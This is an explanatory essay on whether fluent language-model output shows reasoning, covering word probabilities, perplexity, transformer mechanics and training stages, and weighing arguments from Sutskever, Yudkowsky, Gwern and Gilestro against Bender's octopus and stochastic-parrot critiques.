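# Does fluent text show that a language model reasons? What word probabilities can and cannot tell us

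## How a language model assigns probabilities to words

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models. These are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and companies train them on trillions of words. The model writes by choosing a next word according to its probabilities, adding that word to the text and repeating the process. People disagree about what produces the resulting fluent prose, and all sides appeal to the probabilities. Some take the fluency as evidence that the model reasons, others take it as evidence of word statistics alone, and a third group holds that the output cannot show which is right.

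A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Most English words are single tokens, but words in other languages are split more often. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the university textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve German words of an Einstein title. They also imagine a model that, after "so long and thanks for", gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real model would spread its probability over the whole vocabulary, with almost none on words like "wasn't" there. The examples below use whole words to keep the arithmetic readable.

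### From the next word to the whole sentence

Next-word probabilities are enough to fix the probability of any sentence. The chain rule of probability theory makes the connection:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given", so the probability of a sequence is the probability of its first word, times the probability of its second word given the first, and so on to the end. This rule is exact, and the product is called the string probability, or likelihood. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's distribution over strings this way, with one extra factor for a symbol that marks the end of the string.

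Conditional probabilities can be estimated by counting how often each word follows a given context in a large body of text. This is difficult for long contexts, because most of them have never occurred before. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) notes that even the entire web is too small to give good counts for whole sentences. An n-gram model therefore ignores all but the last few words. The simplest useful version, the bigram model, uses only the previous word. It estimates the probability of "bites" after "dog" by dividing the number of times "dog bites" occurs by the number of times "dog" occurs.

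Here is an invented table of such word-pair probabilities.

| Previous word | Next word | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | dog | 0.03 |
| (start) | man | 0.04 |
| (start) | bites | 0.001 |
| dog | bites | 0.02 |
| dog | man | 0.001 |
| man | bites | 0.005 |
| bites | man | 0.05 |
| bites | dog | 0.02 |

"Dog bites man" gets 0.03 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00003. "Man bites dog" gets 0.04 × 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.000004. "Bites dog man" gets 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00000002. (The end symbol would add a factor to each, which the example leaves out.)

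The program contains no rules of grammar and no facts about dogs, yet its counts rank the three orders as most English speakers would. The ranking reflects both grammar and what people tend to write about. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are equally grammatical, so the 7.5-fold gap between them comes from what people write about dogs and men. Counts from journalism textbooks, which quote the old adage that "man bites dog" is news, might well reverse the two. The 200-fold gap between "man bites dog" and "bites dog man" comes mostly from grammar. The numbers alone don't show which gap has which cause.

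Word probabilities estimated from real text reflect more than grammar. Jurafsky and Martin use 9,332 queries to an old restaurant-information system in Berkeley, which give "i want english food" a probability of about 0.000031. Some of the word-pair probabilities reflect syntax, such as how often a verb follows "to". Others reflect the system's purpose (many queries begin with "I") or its users' tastes ("chinese" follows "want" about six times as often as "english" does). Linguists who want to isolate the effect of grammar have to compare sentences that differ in little else.

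### Surprisal and loss

Multiplying many small probabilities soon produces unmanageably small numbers, so researchers work with logarithms. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability. With logarithms to base 2, surprisal is measured in bits. A word with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability one quarter has 2 bits, and an unexpected word has many more. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words. In the invented table, "dog bites man" has a surprisal of 5.1 + 5.6 + 4.3, or about 15.0 bits, compared with 17.9 bits for "man bites dog" and 25.6 for "bites dog man".

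The first stage of training reduces the loss, or cross-entropy, which is the average surprisal over all the tokens in a text. The training program runs the model on a passage, checks the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

Suppose a context continues with "tea" 70 times in 100 and with "coffee" the other 30. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.88 bits there. Raising that probability to 0.9 reduces the loss when "tea" comes up, but it increases the loss on "coffee" enough to raise the average to 1.10 bits. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies, so a model trained only to minimize this loss outputs estimates of how often each continuation occurs in text like its training text.

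Researchers often report loss as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits. It can be thought of as the number of equally likely words the model would be choosing among. Jurafsky and Martin trained three count models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on a separate 1.5 million. The model that used only single-word frequencies had a perplexity of 962. The model that also used the preceding word had a perplexity of 170, and the one that used the two preceding words had a perplexity of 109.

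Researchers still use perplexity to track how well models predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models, tested on code from the company's own codebase. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. So next-token prediction has recently been improving faster than at any time since GPT-3.5. Whether better prediction brings anything one could call reasoning is a separate question, and Jurafsky and Martin caution that lower perplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task.

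### Scoring a sentence and sampling one

A model's probabilities can be used for scoring or sampling, which people tend to confuse when they argue about fluency. In scoring, the researcher supplies all the text, and the model computes the probability of each token in turn. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. In sampling, the program generates text by drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. It then appends the token to the text, computes a new distribution and draws again.

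Fluent output is sampled from the high-probability end of the model's distribution, so it reveals little about how the model ranks sentences it would hardly ever produce. Researchers can study those sentences by scoring them, or computing the probability the model assigns to each. They can score "bites dog man", for example, even if the model would almost never generate it. They can also use scoring instead of asking the model a question. *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) classifies a sentence as favourable or not by comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as its next token.

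Both uses go back to the American mathematician Claude Shannon, who studied how to transmit messages efficiently. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) treated written language as a process that produces symbols according to probabilities, and printed samples generated this way. Letters drawn with equal probability produced gibberish, while words drawn using the word-pair probabilities of English produced phrases like "attack on an English writer that the character of this". Shannon noticed that the samples resembled English over about twice the range that the statistics covered. He had set meaning aside at the start of the paper, writing that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem."

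Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) measured how predictable English is. A person guessed a hidden passage letter by letter, learning the right answer after each guess, and got 89 of 129 letters right. Most errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables. From longer experiments, Shannon estimated that a letter carries about one bit of information to someone who has seen the 100 letters before it. The estimate from counts of three-letter sequences was about 3.3 bits, so distant context makes letters much more predictable, which short-range counts miss. Shannon wrote that the guessers drew on an implicit knowledge of "the statistics of the language", but they could also follow what the passage was about. People now disagree about whether language models predict text from statistics alone or also from some understanding of it.

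Another weakness of count models is that they copy more as they become more fluent, which is one reason to suspect recall when a machine produces fluent text. Jurafsky and Martin sampled from models of Shakespeare's works, and the text grew more Shakespearean as the counted sequences lengthened from one word to four, or from no context to three words of context. But the four-word model produced "It cannot be but so", which appears word for word in *King John*. The phrase "It cannot be" has only six continuations in the collected works.

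### How a transformer computes its probabilities

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer turns a context into a distribution over the next token in one sweep of calculation, the forward pass:

1. The program replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that training has set. Tokens that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar lists.
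2. An attention step lets each position take in information from earlier ones. For every token it computes weights on the preceding tokens and mixes in their vectors accordingly. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention can carry information about "class" to the position of "it". Several attention heads work in parallel, and different heads can track different relationships.
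3. A small network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention and this transformation together make up one layer, and the output of each layer is the input to the next. By the upper layers the vector at "it" reflects much more than the word "it".
4. From the final vector at the last position, the model computes one score for each token in the vocabulary.
5. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. With only three tokens, scores of 3, 2 and 0 would become about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, rounded.

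The program appends the first token to the text and runs the model again to produce the second. Each run uses a fixed number of layers, which limits how much the model can compute before it produces a token.

A transformer computes word probabilities from its weights, whereas a bigram model looks up counts in a table. The bigram model divides one stored count by another, so a pair that never occurred gets a probability of zero unless engineers move a little probability to unseen pairs. Engineers can also build very large tables. One project that Jurafsky and Martin describe retrieves counts for sequences of any length from 5 trillion tokens. But even a table that large has counts only for the exact sequences that occur in its text. A transformer applies the same weights to every input, including inputs that nobody has written before. Because "hard" and "difficult" have similar embeddings,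 an adjustment that training makes for one affects predictions about the other.

The weights also don't have room for a full record of the training text. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion weights and learned from more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 37 tokens for each weight. Transformers do memorise some passages word for word, as Millière and Buckner note, but they can memorise only a limited amount. So a transformer is more than a big table of counts. This doesn't show that it reasons, since a formula can combine many remembered cases without containing anything like a chain of inference.

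### Base models, instruction-tuned models and reasoning models

Everything so far describes a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Base models are poor assistants. Jurafsky and Martin give an early example in which a model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and replied with another instruction, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a sensible prediction, since one such exercise often follows another on a page.

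Developers therefore train the model further. In instruction tuning, they train it on instructions paired with suitable responses. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but only the response tokens count towards the adjustments, so its probabilities move towards the good replies in that collection. A round of preference training usually follows. People or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and the training raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The preferred response need not be true. In one example that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, it includes the claim that processed foods sold in bottles are called smoothies.

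A reasoning model goes through a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which a program checks its responses, such as answers to mathematics problems, and rewards the correct ones. The model learns to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The name "reasoning model" refers to this training and style of output, whether or not the written steps are the ones that produce the answer.

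After these stages, a model still outputs a distribution over tokens, and the chain rule still turns it into string probabilities, but those probabilities estimate something different. In the tea and coffee example, suppose training gives a reward of 1 for "tea" and 0 for "coffee". The average reward then equals the probability of "tea", so it is highest when that probability is 1, whatever people usually write. Developers often add a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, which makes the shift only partial. A high probability now means some blend of "this is common in text" and "this earned reward", so comparisons between a model's probabilities and the frequency of text should use a base model. The same distinction applies to the published loss figures. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss measures the raw pretrained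 model and does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage.

### The objective and the mechanism

A language model's objective is the score that training improves, and its mechanism is the calculation that the trained weights carry out to score well. Sceptics often say that these systems just predict the next word, which describes the objective but leaves out the mechanism. A table of word pairs and a transformer can share an objective, with the same training text and the same loss, and have almost nothing in common inside.

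Suppose, for example, that the training text contains many lines like "37 + 48 = 85". A model could store the lines it has seen in training. It could learn rough regularities, such as that the last digit of the sum depends on the last digits of the two numbers, and guess the rest. Or its weights could implement a procedure that adds the columns and carries. Each method lowers the loss to the extent that it puts probability on "85", and the loss doesn't measure which method the model used.

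Millière and Buckner use the name "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing but predict tokens, and so cannot reason. They argue that the inference overlooks later training, which optimises models for things other than predicting text, and that it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. One might compare evolution, which favours reproduction but has also produced organs that are not reproductive.

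A low loss shows that a model predicts text well, but not how it does so, and is therefore not enough to show that the model reasons. Knowing the objective, architecture and training text can rule out some mechanisms. To choose among the rest, researchers have to study the trained model itself, by testing it on cases where they would produce different results and by examining its internal computations.

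### Three claims that the debate runs together

"The model writes like a person, so it must be thinking" passes through three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the output is fluent, meaning grammatical, connected and suited to its context. Nobody seriously disputes this for current models. Fluency comes in degrees, and even the text Shannon generated using word pairs was slightly fluent.

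New sentences are not enough to establish the stronger claim that a model computes something beyond recall. Millière and Buckner report that large models produce text absent from their training data, but so does a bigram model, which strings familiar word pairs into sequences nobody has written. They also describe a more careful sceptical position, that models interpolate, which means they do well on cases close to their training examples and become unreliable far from them. Reasoning here means reaching an answer by combining intermediate results in a way that also works on new cases. If a model does this internally without showing it in the text, this is called hidden cognition.

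The strongest claim is that the model has cognition in a richer sense, with beliefs, goals or an understanding of what its words refer to. The dispute is partly about words, because researchers use "understanding" and "belief" in different ways and can agree on every experiment while disagreeing about the label. (Consciousness is a separate question, and none of these claims depends on it.) Evidence of computation beyond recall is not automatically evidence of this richer cognition. A pocket calculator uses intermediate results and a general method to multiply numbers that nobody has multiplied before, but hardly anyone thinks it has beliefs about them.

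## The case that predicting text well requires reasoning

People who credit language models with reasoning usually rely on one of two arguments. The first is that much of what people write results from thinking or from events, so a program trained to predict text must somehow do the thinking or keep track of the events if it predicts well enough. The second is that we infer that people and animals think from how they behave, so anyone who refuses to infer the same about a model from its output needs to give a reason.

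### Text as a trace of what produced it

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a well-known version of the argument from the objective in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He said that to predict the next token well, a program has to understand "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He granted that this is statistics, but he argued that people's words follow patterns because people have thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a program that captures the patterns closely has to capture some of what causes them.

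Ilya Sutskever used a detective novel as his example in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, published as *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI) and Jensen Huang (NVIDIA CEO)* (2023). He imagined a complicated plot that ends with the detective gathering everyone to name the culprit. The next word to predict is that name. Word statistics might narrow it down to the characters in the book, but a predictor has to use the clues to do better. It was apparently Huang who added that this takes a fair amount of reasoning. Sutskever replied that reasoning isn't very well defined, and that it still lagged behind the networks' other abilities.

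*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* gives a harder example. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of advanced AI. In the example, a student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks in silence before answering. The transcript records only the answer. To predict a new answer the first time it appeared, a program would have to be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. This is a better example than the novel because an experienced reader can sometimes guess a culprit from the conventions of the genre.

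Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. What people write depends on what they have thought and on what has happened.
2. In some places the next token depends on a chain of inference, and neither familiar phrasing nor a remembered passage gives it away.
3. A program that reliably gives the right token a high probability in such places, in text it has not seen before, must carry out an inference that does the same work.
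4. Training favours any change to the weights that improves predictions in such places.
5. Training has produced models that do predict well in such places.
6. Those models therefore reason.

The first three steps concern what good prediction would require, and they are hard to fault if "reasoning" means combining intermediate results in a way that works on new cases. The supplement's claim about the professor is also conditional. The fourth step describes a pressure on the model, and the fifth is a factual claim about how much that pressure has affected real models.

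In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argued that the difficulty of predicting text doesn't stop at human ability. His example was a list, which he said probably exists somewhere on the internet, of numbers each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The person who wrote the list only had to multiply, but a program that predicts the primes from the product has to factor it, which is far harder for large numbers. Yudkowsky said that GPT obviously wouldn't manage this, so the example also shows that a model can be trained on a task that demands a certain computation and never learn to perform it.

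Text also leaves things out. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, model communication with an intended meaning M, an utterance U and a context C. They use entropy, or average surprisal, written H, to measure how uncertain the meaning remains for someone who has only the words:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who knows the context, and the second is the ambiguity that the context would remove. In an example Cheng and Cotterell take from Wittgenstein, a builder shouts "Slab!" because he wants someone to bring him one, but the word alone doesn't make that clear. If the word left two equally likely meanings open, no program could pick the right one more than half the time, however much text it had learned from. This limits how much of the "underlying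 reality" a model can recover from words. The limit matters less for the claim about reasoning, because the clues in a detective novel are on the page. The context in Cheng and Cotterell's model also includes earlier conversation, which a language model can often read.

### What a rare inference is worth

Most tokens are easy to predict, so training might neglect the few that need an inference. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on an inference, and a model that can make it saves 5 bits there. Five bits is the difference between 32 equally likely suspects and certainty about one of them. Averaged over all tokens, the saving is 5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0005 bits per token.

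A saving of 0.0005 bits per token would be too small to notice in a model's overall score. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) measured a perplexity of 12.49 per token for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, with a margin of error of 4.42. The saving would lower that perplexity to about 12.486. But 10 trillion tokens of training text would contain a billion of these cases, worth 5 billion bits in total, and each one would push the weights slightly towards a change that helps with all of them. A difference in loss too small to measure could therefore accompany a large difference in what the model can do.

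The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made a similar argument in *Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Early in training, a model improves a lot by learning simple things like letter frequencies and spelling, but later gains are much smaller. A model that always gets "he" and "she" right after a name like Janelle would beat one that guesses at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, although any human reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Gwern concluded that gaining the last fractions of a bit requires most of what we think of as intelligence.

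The billion cases may have little in common, however. If they all call for the same kind of inference, the model gets plenty of practice. If they call for a billion different ones, it sees each of them once. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory around this. They suppose that prediction draws on a long list of separate skills, called quanta, and that a model either has a given quantum or lacks it. The value of a quantum is the share of tokens that call for it times the bits it saves on each. If all quanta save the same number of bits, a model should learn the most common ones first. Suppose the *k*th most common quantum has a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. Adding up the loss from all the quanta that a model still lacks after learning *n* of them gives

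L(n) − L(∞) ∝ n^−α

Here L(n) is the model's average loss and L(∞) is the loss that would remain if it had every quantum. For Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083. If the theory holds for these models, halving the avoidable loss requires roughly 4,200 times as many quanta, so a small improvement in average loss can reflect many new skills.

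They tested the idea on an artificial task of 500 small puzzles, some much more common than others. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The pattern was less clean in real text, where most tokens improved at several model sizes, as though each prediction depended on several quanta. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that Kangaslahti and colleagues more recently split the loss of language models by groups of examples and found breakthroughs hidden in the average.

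The theory also implies that training will miss some inferences. It assumes that a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, and an inference that appears once per trillion tokens appears only ten times in 10 trillion. Training on the same text again doesn't help, because repeated passes create no new rare skills (*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, 2026).

Even a common quantum need not involve reasoning, because Michaud and colleagues' definition covers stored facts as well as algorithms. Training favours whichever saves the same bits using less of the network's capacity. For addition, the outcome depends on how many sums the model has to cover. Gwern guessed that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method would take up. But there are 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers, and about 8 × 10¹⁹ sums of two ten-digit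 numbers. At some point, learning to add takes less space than storing the answers. The argument from the objective is strongest when, as here, the possible questions vastly outnumber what a model could store and one compact method answers them all. It is weaker for inferences that come up in only a few familiar forms.

### People are worse at predicting text

People are worse than even small language models at predicting the next token, which is not what one would expect if good prediction required good reasoning. Shlegeris and colleagues had 60 people guess the next token in passages from the web, and told them the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and GPT-Neo-125M, which is tiny by today's standards, beat every participant. Practice made little difference, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses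 did about as well as everyone else.

Part of the gap between the models and people came from how the text was split into tokens, and the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. Still, hardly anyone would say that GPT-Neo-125M reasoned better than the people it beat. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that models may owe some of their advantage to stored general knowledge, and that they could predict better than people and still plan poorly.

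This undermines part of Gwern's case, which assumed that people were still well ahead of models, at about 0.7 bits per character, and that the gap included common sense and logic. But Gwern's conclusion was about a model that predicts as well as a person "for every string", and a better average doesn't establish that. A model can predict names, dates and set phrases better than a person does and still do worse on the line where the detective names the culprit. *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* (Gomes and Shyam, 2024) makes the related point that scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and data, are much worse at forecasting scores on reasoning tests than at forecasting loss.

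Gwern had doubts of his own. He called the argument "logically impeccable" and still found it unconvincing, since nobody could prove that a real model would ever reach such a low loss, and doing so might take more text than exists. So the fifth step needs direct evidence from the places where an inference is required. (How much computation such predictions demand is a matter for formal results, which come later.)

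Developers no longer rely on this diluted signal alone. When reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving a problem, the reward depends on the final answer, so the 9,999 easy tokens no longer outweigh the inference. This makes it more plausible that today's models reason, but for a different reason from Sutskever's, because models are now rewarded for correct answers as well as trained to predict text.

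### The job and the mechanism

Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) also criticizes the redescription fallacy, which treats the training objective as a full account of the model. Alexander argues that the fallacy confuses several levels of explanation. At the top level, evolution shaped the human genome, and AI companies designed the models' learning algorithms. At the next level, the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input, and a model learns by predicting the next token. The procedures learned this way form a third level. A child may learn to add partly because addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but an adult doing sums just follows steps such as carrying the one. The lowest level is the machinery that implements these procedures, which looks strange in both brains and models.

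On this view, "next-token predictor" describes how a model learned, not the procedures it uses. Alexander argues that the same is true of people, who also learn by prediction. His comparison relies on predictive coding, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts itself when it is wrong. He calls this a "very close (not exact) analogue" of next-token training.

The differences between brains and language models matter more than that phrase suggests. Predictive coding is an influential theory, but neuroscientists dispute how much of the brain's activity it explains. A person can also test a prediction by reaching for the cup, while a base model's predictions don't change the text it learns from. One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that people also generate and evaluate what they say, and have motives for saying it. Sutskever told Huang that a person hears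 about a billion words in a lifetime, so 10 trillion tokens is something like 10,000 lifetimes of language. A model trained on that much text can often recall what a person would have to work out.

Even without the brain comparison, Alexander's argument is enough to reject the inference from the training objective that a model can't reason. It doesn't support the opposite inference either, since a table of word pairs is also built to predict the next word. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, where he wrote that how a model does its most useful thinking "isn't determined by the loss function alone". Alexander also claims that the inside of a language model probably looks like a model of the world, much like a person's. The levels argument can't establish this, and he instead cites research on how Claude internally tracks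 its position in a line of text.

### The argument from behaviour

We judge whether other people can reason by their behavior, without examining their neurons, and at least in principle we judge animals the same way. In *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, describes an experiment by Loukola and colleagues in which bumblebees watched a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. When tested alone, the bees rolled the nearest ball, even though they had seen a more distant one moved. They had learned something about the task beyond the movements they saw. Gilestro argues that comparable flexibility in a machine should count as evidence of intelligence, though not as proof.

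Andy Masley observes in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (2026) that people who say AI can't "really think" go on to make predictions. They predict, for example, that it won't discover anything new, or that it will fail when it has to carry a line of reasoning through to an unfamiliar case. Those predictions can turn out to be wrong, so the dispute is about more than the word "think". A dispute about the word alone would be like insisting that only animals can really lift things, and Masley points out that nobody makes that objection when we say that forklifts lift things.

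Gilestro's "mimicry trap" is a way of avoiding that test. Someone starts out convinced that a certain kind of thing can't be intelligent. It then does something that would count as intelligent in another case, and they reclassify the performance as imitation, so that nothing it does could ever change their mind. Gilestro offers seven tests for spotting this:

| Test | Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
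| Falsifiability | What evidence would change your mind? | No result would be enough |
| Invisible absence | Is the missing quality unobservable? | The critic accepts the output but denies an "essence" |
| Ontological precedence | Does the verdict follow from what the thing is? | The conclusion is the same whatever the thing does |
| Consistency | Would you apply this standard to people? | Machines face a stricter one |
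| Goal-post | Did the criterion change once a machine met it? | A respected test loses its standing when a machine passes |
| Mechanism | Is the objection to how the machine did it? | The process cancels out the performance |
| Contamination | Does having learned something disqualify it? | Training counts against machines, but education doesn't count against people |

Gilestro considers a position to be in the trap if it fails any one of the first three. The other four describe objections that can be sound in a particular case, and he counts them only when someone uses them indiscriminately.

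He condenses the first three into a challenge. Suppose models keep improving as they have over the past five years, until they match or exceed experts on new problems. At what point would a sceptic concede that this is no longer mimicry? The sceptic has to commit in advance to an answer that can be measured and would count equally for a person or an animal. Bayes' rule shows why an unobservable essence can't meet these conditions. If the evidence is equally likely with or without the essence, no amount of it changes the odds that the essence is present.

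The challenge works well against slogans such as "stochastic parrot", one of Gilestro's targets. But it tests how people hold a view, and a sceptic who can't answer may still be right about the models. There is also a good reason to treat models differently from bees, because a model may well have seen a test question, or hundreds like it, in its training text. Examiners write new questions every year to guard against the same problem in people. Gilestro accepts controls of this kind, and in his best example recall is an unlikely explanation. Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think on 700 open problems from a database of Paul Erdős's questions, and mathematicians verified its new solutions to five of them.

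He also says that several stronger objections avoid the trap, including that a model's words have no connection to perception and action. He then asks his own side what failures would justify crediting current systems with less intelligence.

Gilestro's most important concession is that he limits his strongest claims to models that work with tools, memory and feedback, or as part of larger products. He makes weaker claims about models tuned for chat, and very few about base models. This makes his argument hard to combine with Sutskever's, which is about what next-token prediction alone can produce. The Erdős solutions came from an agent that had further training and ran inside a larger system, so they are much better evidence that the whole system can reason than that next-token prediction taught it to reason.

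GPT-4's exam results suggest that most of its ability to pass exams came from learning to predict text, before it was trained on human preferences. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (2024) reports that the base version scored 90% on a microeconomics exam and the preference-trained version scored 77%, while the two did about equally well on a broad set of tests. We can't tell from these scores whether GPT-4 was reasoning or remembering economics questions.

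## The case that fluent text shows only word statistics

Sceptics aren't surprised that a program trained to predict text does well in exams, since exams consist of text too. The best-known sceptic, University of Washington linguist Emily Bender, argues that people mistake a model's skill with words for a grasp of what the words are about. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues that models mostly retrieve and recombine solutions from their training text.

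### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, claim that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. By meaning they mean a relation between form and something outside language, which they write as

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents, or things people want to get across. M pairs each expression with the intents that people can use it to convey. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants an actual window opened. On this definition, understanding means working back from the expression to the intent.

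Listeners work out what a speaker intends by starting from an expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same in every context, and adding what they know about the speaker and the situation. Bender and Koller borrow the example "Never ask two China trips to the same party", in which a "China trip" is a person who has recently been to China, a sense no dictionary lists. A model's training text contains the expressions without the speakers' intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of it would be enough to learn meaning. They grant that models learn some reflection of meaning, such as which words are similar.

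Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns. He eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately, and he notices that some words occur in similar contexts and can replace one another. Then he cuts the cable and answers A himself, pretending to be B.

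While A chats about her day, O can reply convincingly because small talk only has to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O can't help, and this failure would reveal that he isn't B.

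Bender and Koller typed a version of the bear message into a demonstration of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but this doesn't show that they have solved O's problem, because their training text includes survival manuals, while O had only two people's messages to learn from. The coconut catapult illustrates the problem better, because O couldn't pick out a coconut from a pile of objects, however good his replies were.

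Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but never shown what a program does when it runs. They argue that asking this model to execute a program would be unfair because its training data lacks what it would need. But colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. Bender and Koller accept that a learner equipped to recognise these tests would have partial grounding, meaning some connection between the code and what it does.

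That concession matters more now than in 2020, because developers reward reasoning models for code that runs correctly. This gives the models information about what programs do as well as how they look. Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only to predict text, so it applies most directly to base models. But the text used to train base models can also contain such information, since web pages often show a program next to its output.

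### The stochastic parrot

The phrase "stochastic parrot", in which "stochastic" means governed by chance, comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Most of the paper is about the risks of building ever larger models, including environmental harm and the prejudices in their training text. It defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using information about how they combine but no reference to meaning. Bender and colleagues add that no communicative intent, model of the world or model of the reader's state of mind lies behind the text. Their reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the machine cannot do so.

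This reason supports the claim about intent better than the claim about the world. A program without any intent to communicate could still track which room each character in a story is in, if that improved its predictions. The training data alone can't show whether models do this, because it depends on their internal activity. Similarly, the word "haphazardly" fits the random draw that picks a token, but not the calculation that gave one token a probability of 0.9 and another almost none.

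Bender and Koller also cite two experiments from 2019 on BERT, a Google model that had set records on tests of language understanding. Niven and Kao took a test of reasoning about arguments and added altered versions of its questions, so that particular words no longer predicted the answer. BERT's accuracy fell to chance. McCoy and colleagues studied a test that asks whether one sentence follows from another, and found that BERT relied on how many words the two shared. On questions designed so that this shortcut gave the wrong answer, it scored well below chance. These results are good reasons to doubt that BERT's high scores came from reasoning, but finding out whether later models use the same shortcuts requires new experiments on those models.

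Bender has kept the core of the argument. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, writes that chatbots are more complex than older programs but "at a fundamental level they are also only manipulating linguistic form". She also proposes what she calls an alternative hypothesis to claims of reasoning, which is that the system models which words tend to occur where and repeatedly outputs likely next words, and that testers misinterpret the result as reasoning. This is more cautious than the 2021 paper's flat statement that "no actual language understanding is taking place".

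A month later, in her lecture slides *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) described the octopus as an intelligent learner who learns only patterns in form. She summarized the parrot paper mostly by its harms, including that machines generating synthetic text can mislead people. Margaret Mitchell, listed on the 2021 paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", also returned to the phrase in 2026, in the post *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*. The paper had defined the phrase for language models, which are only one of the technologies that companies sell as AI.

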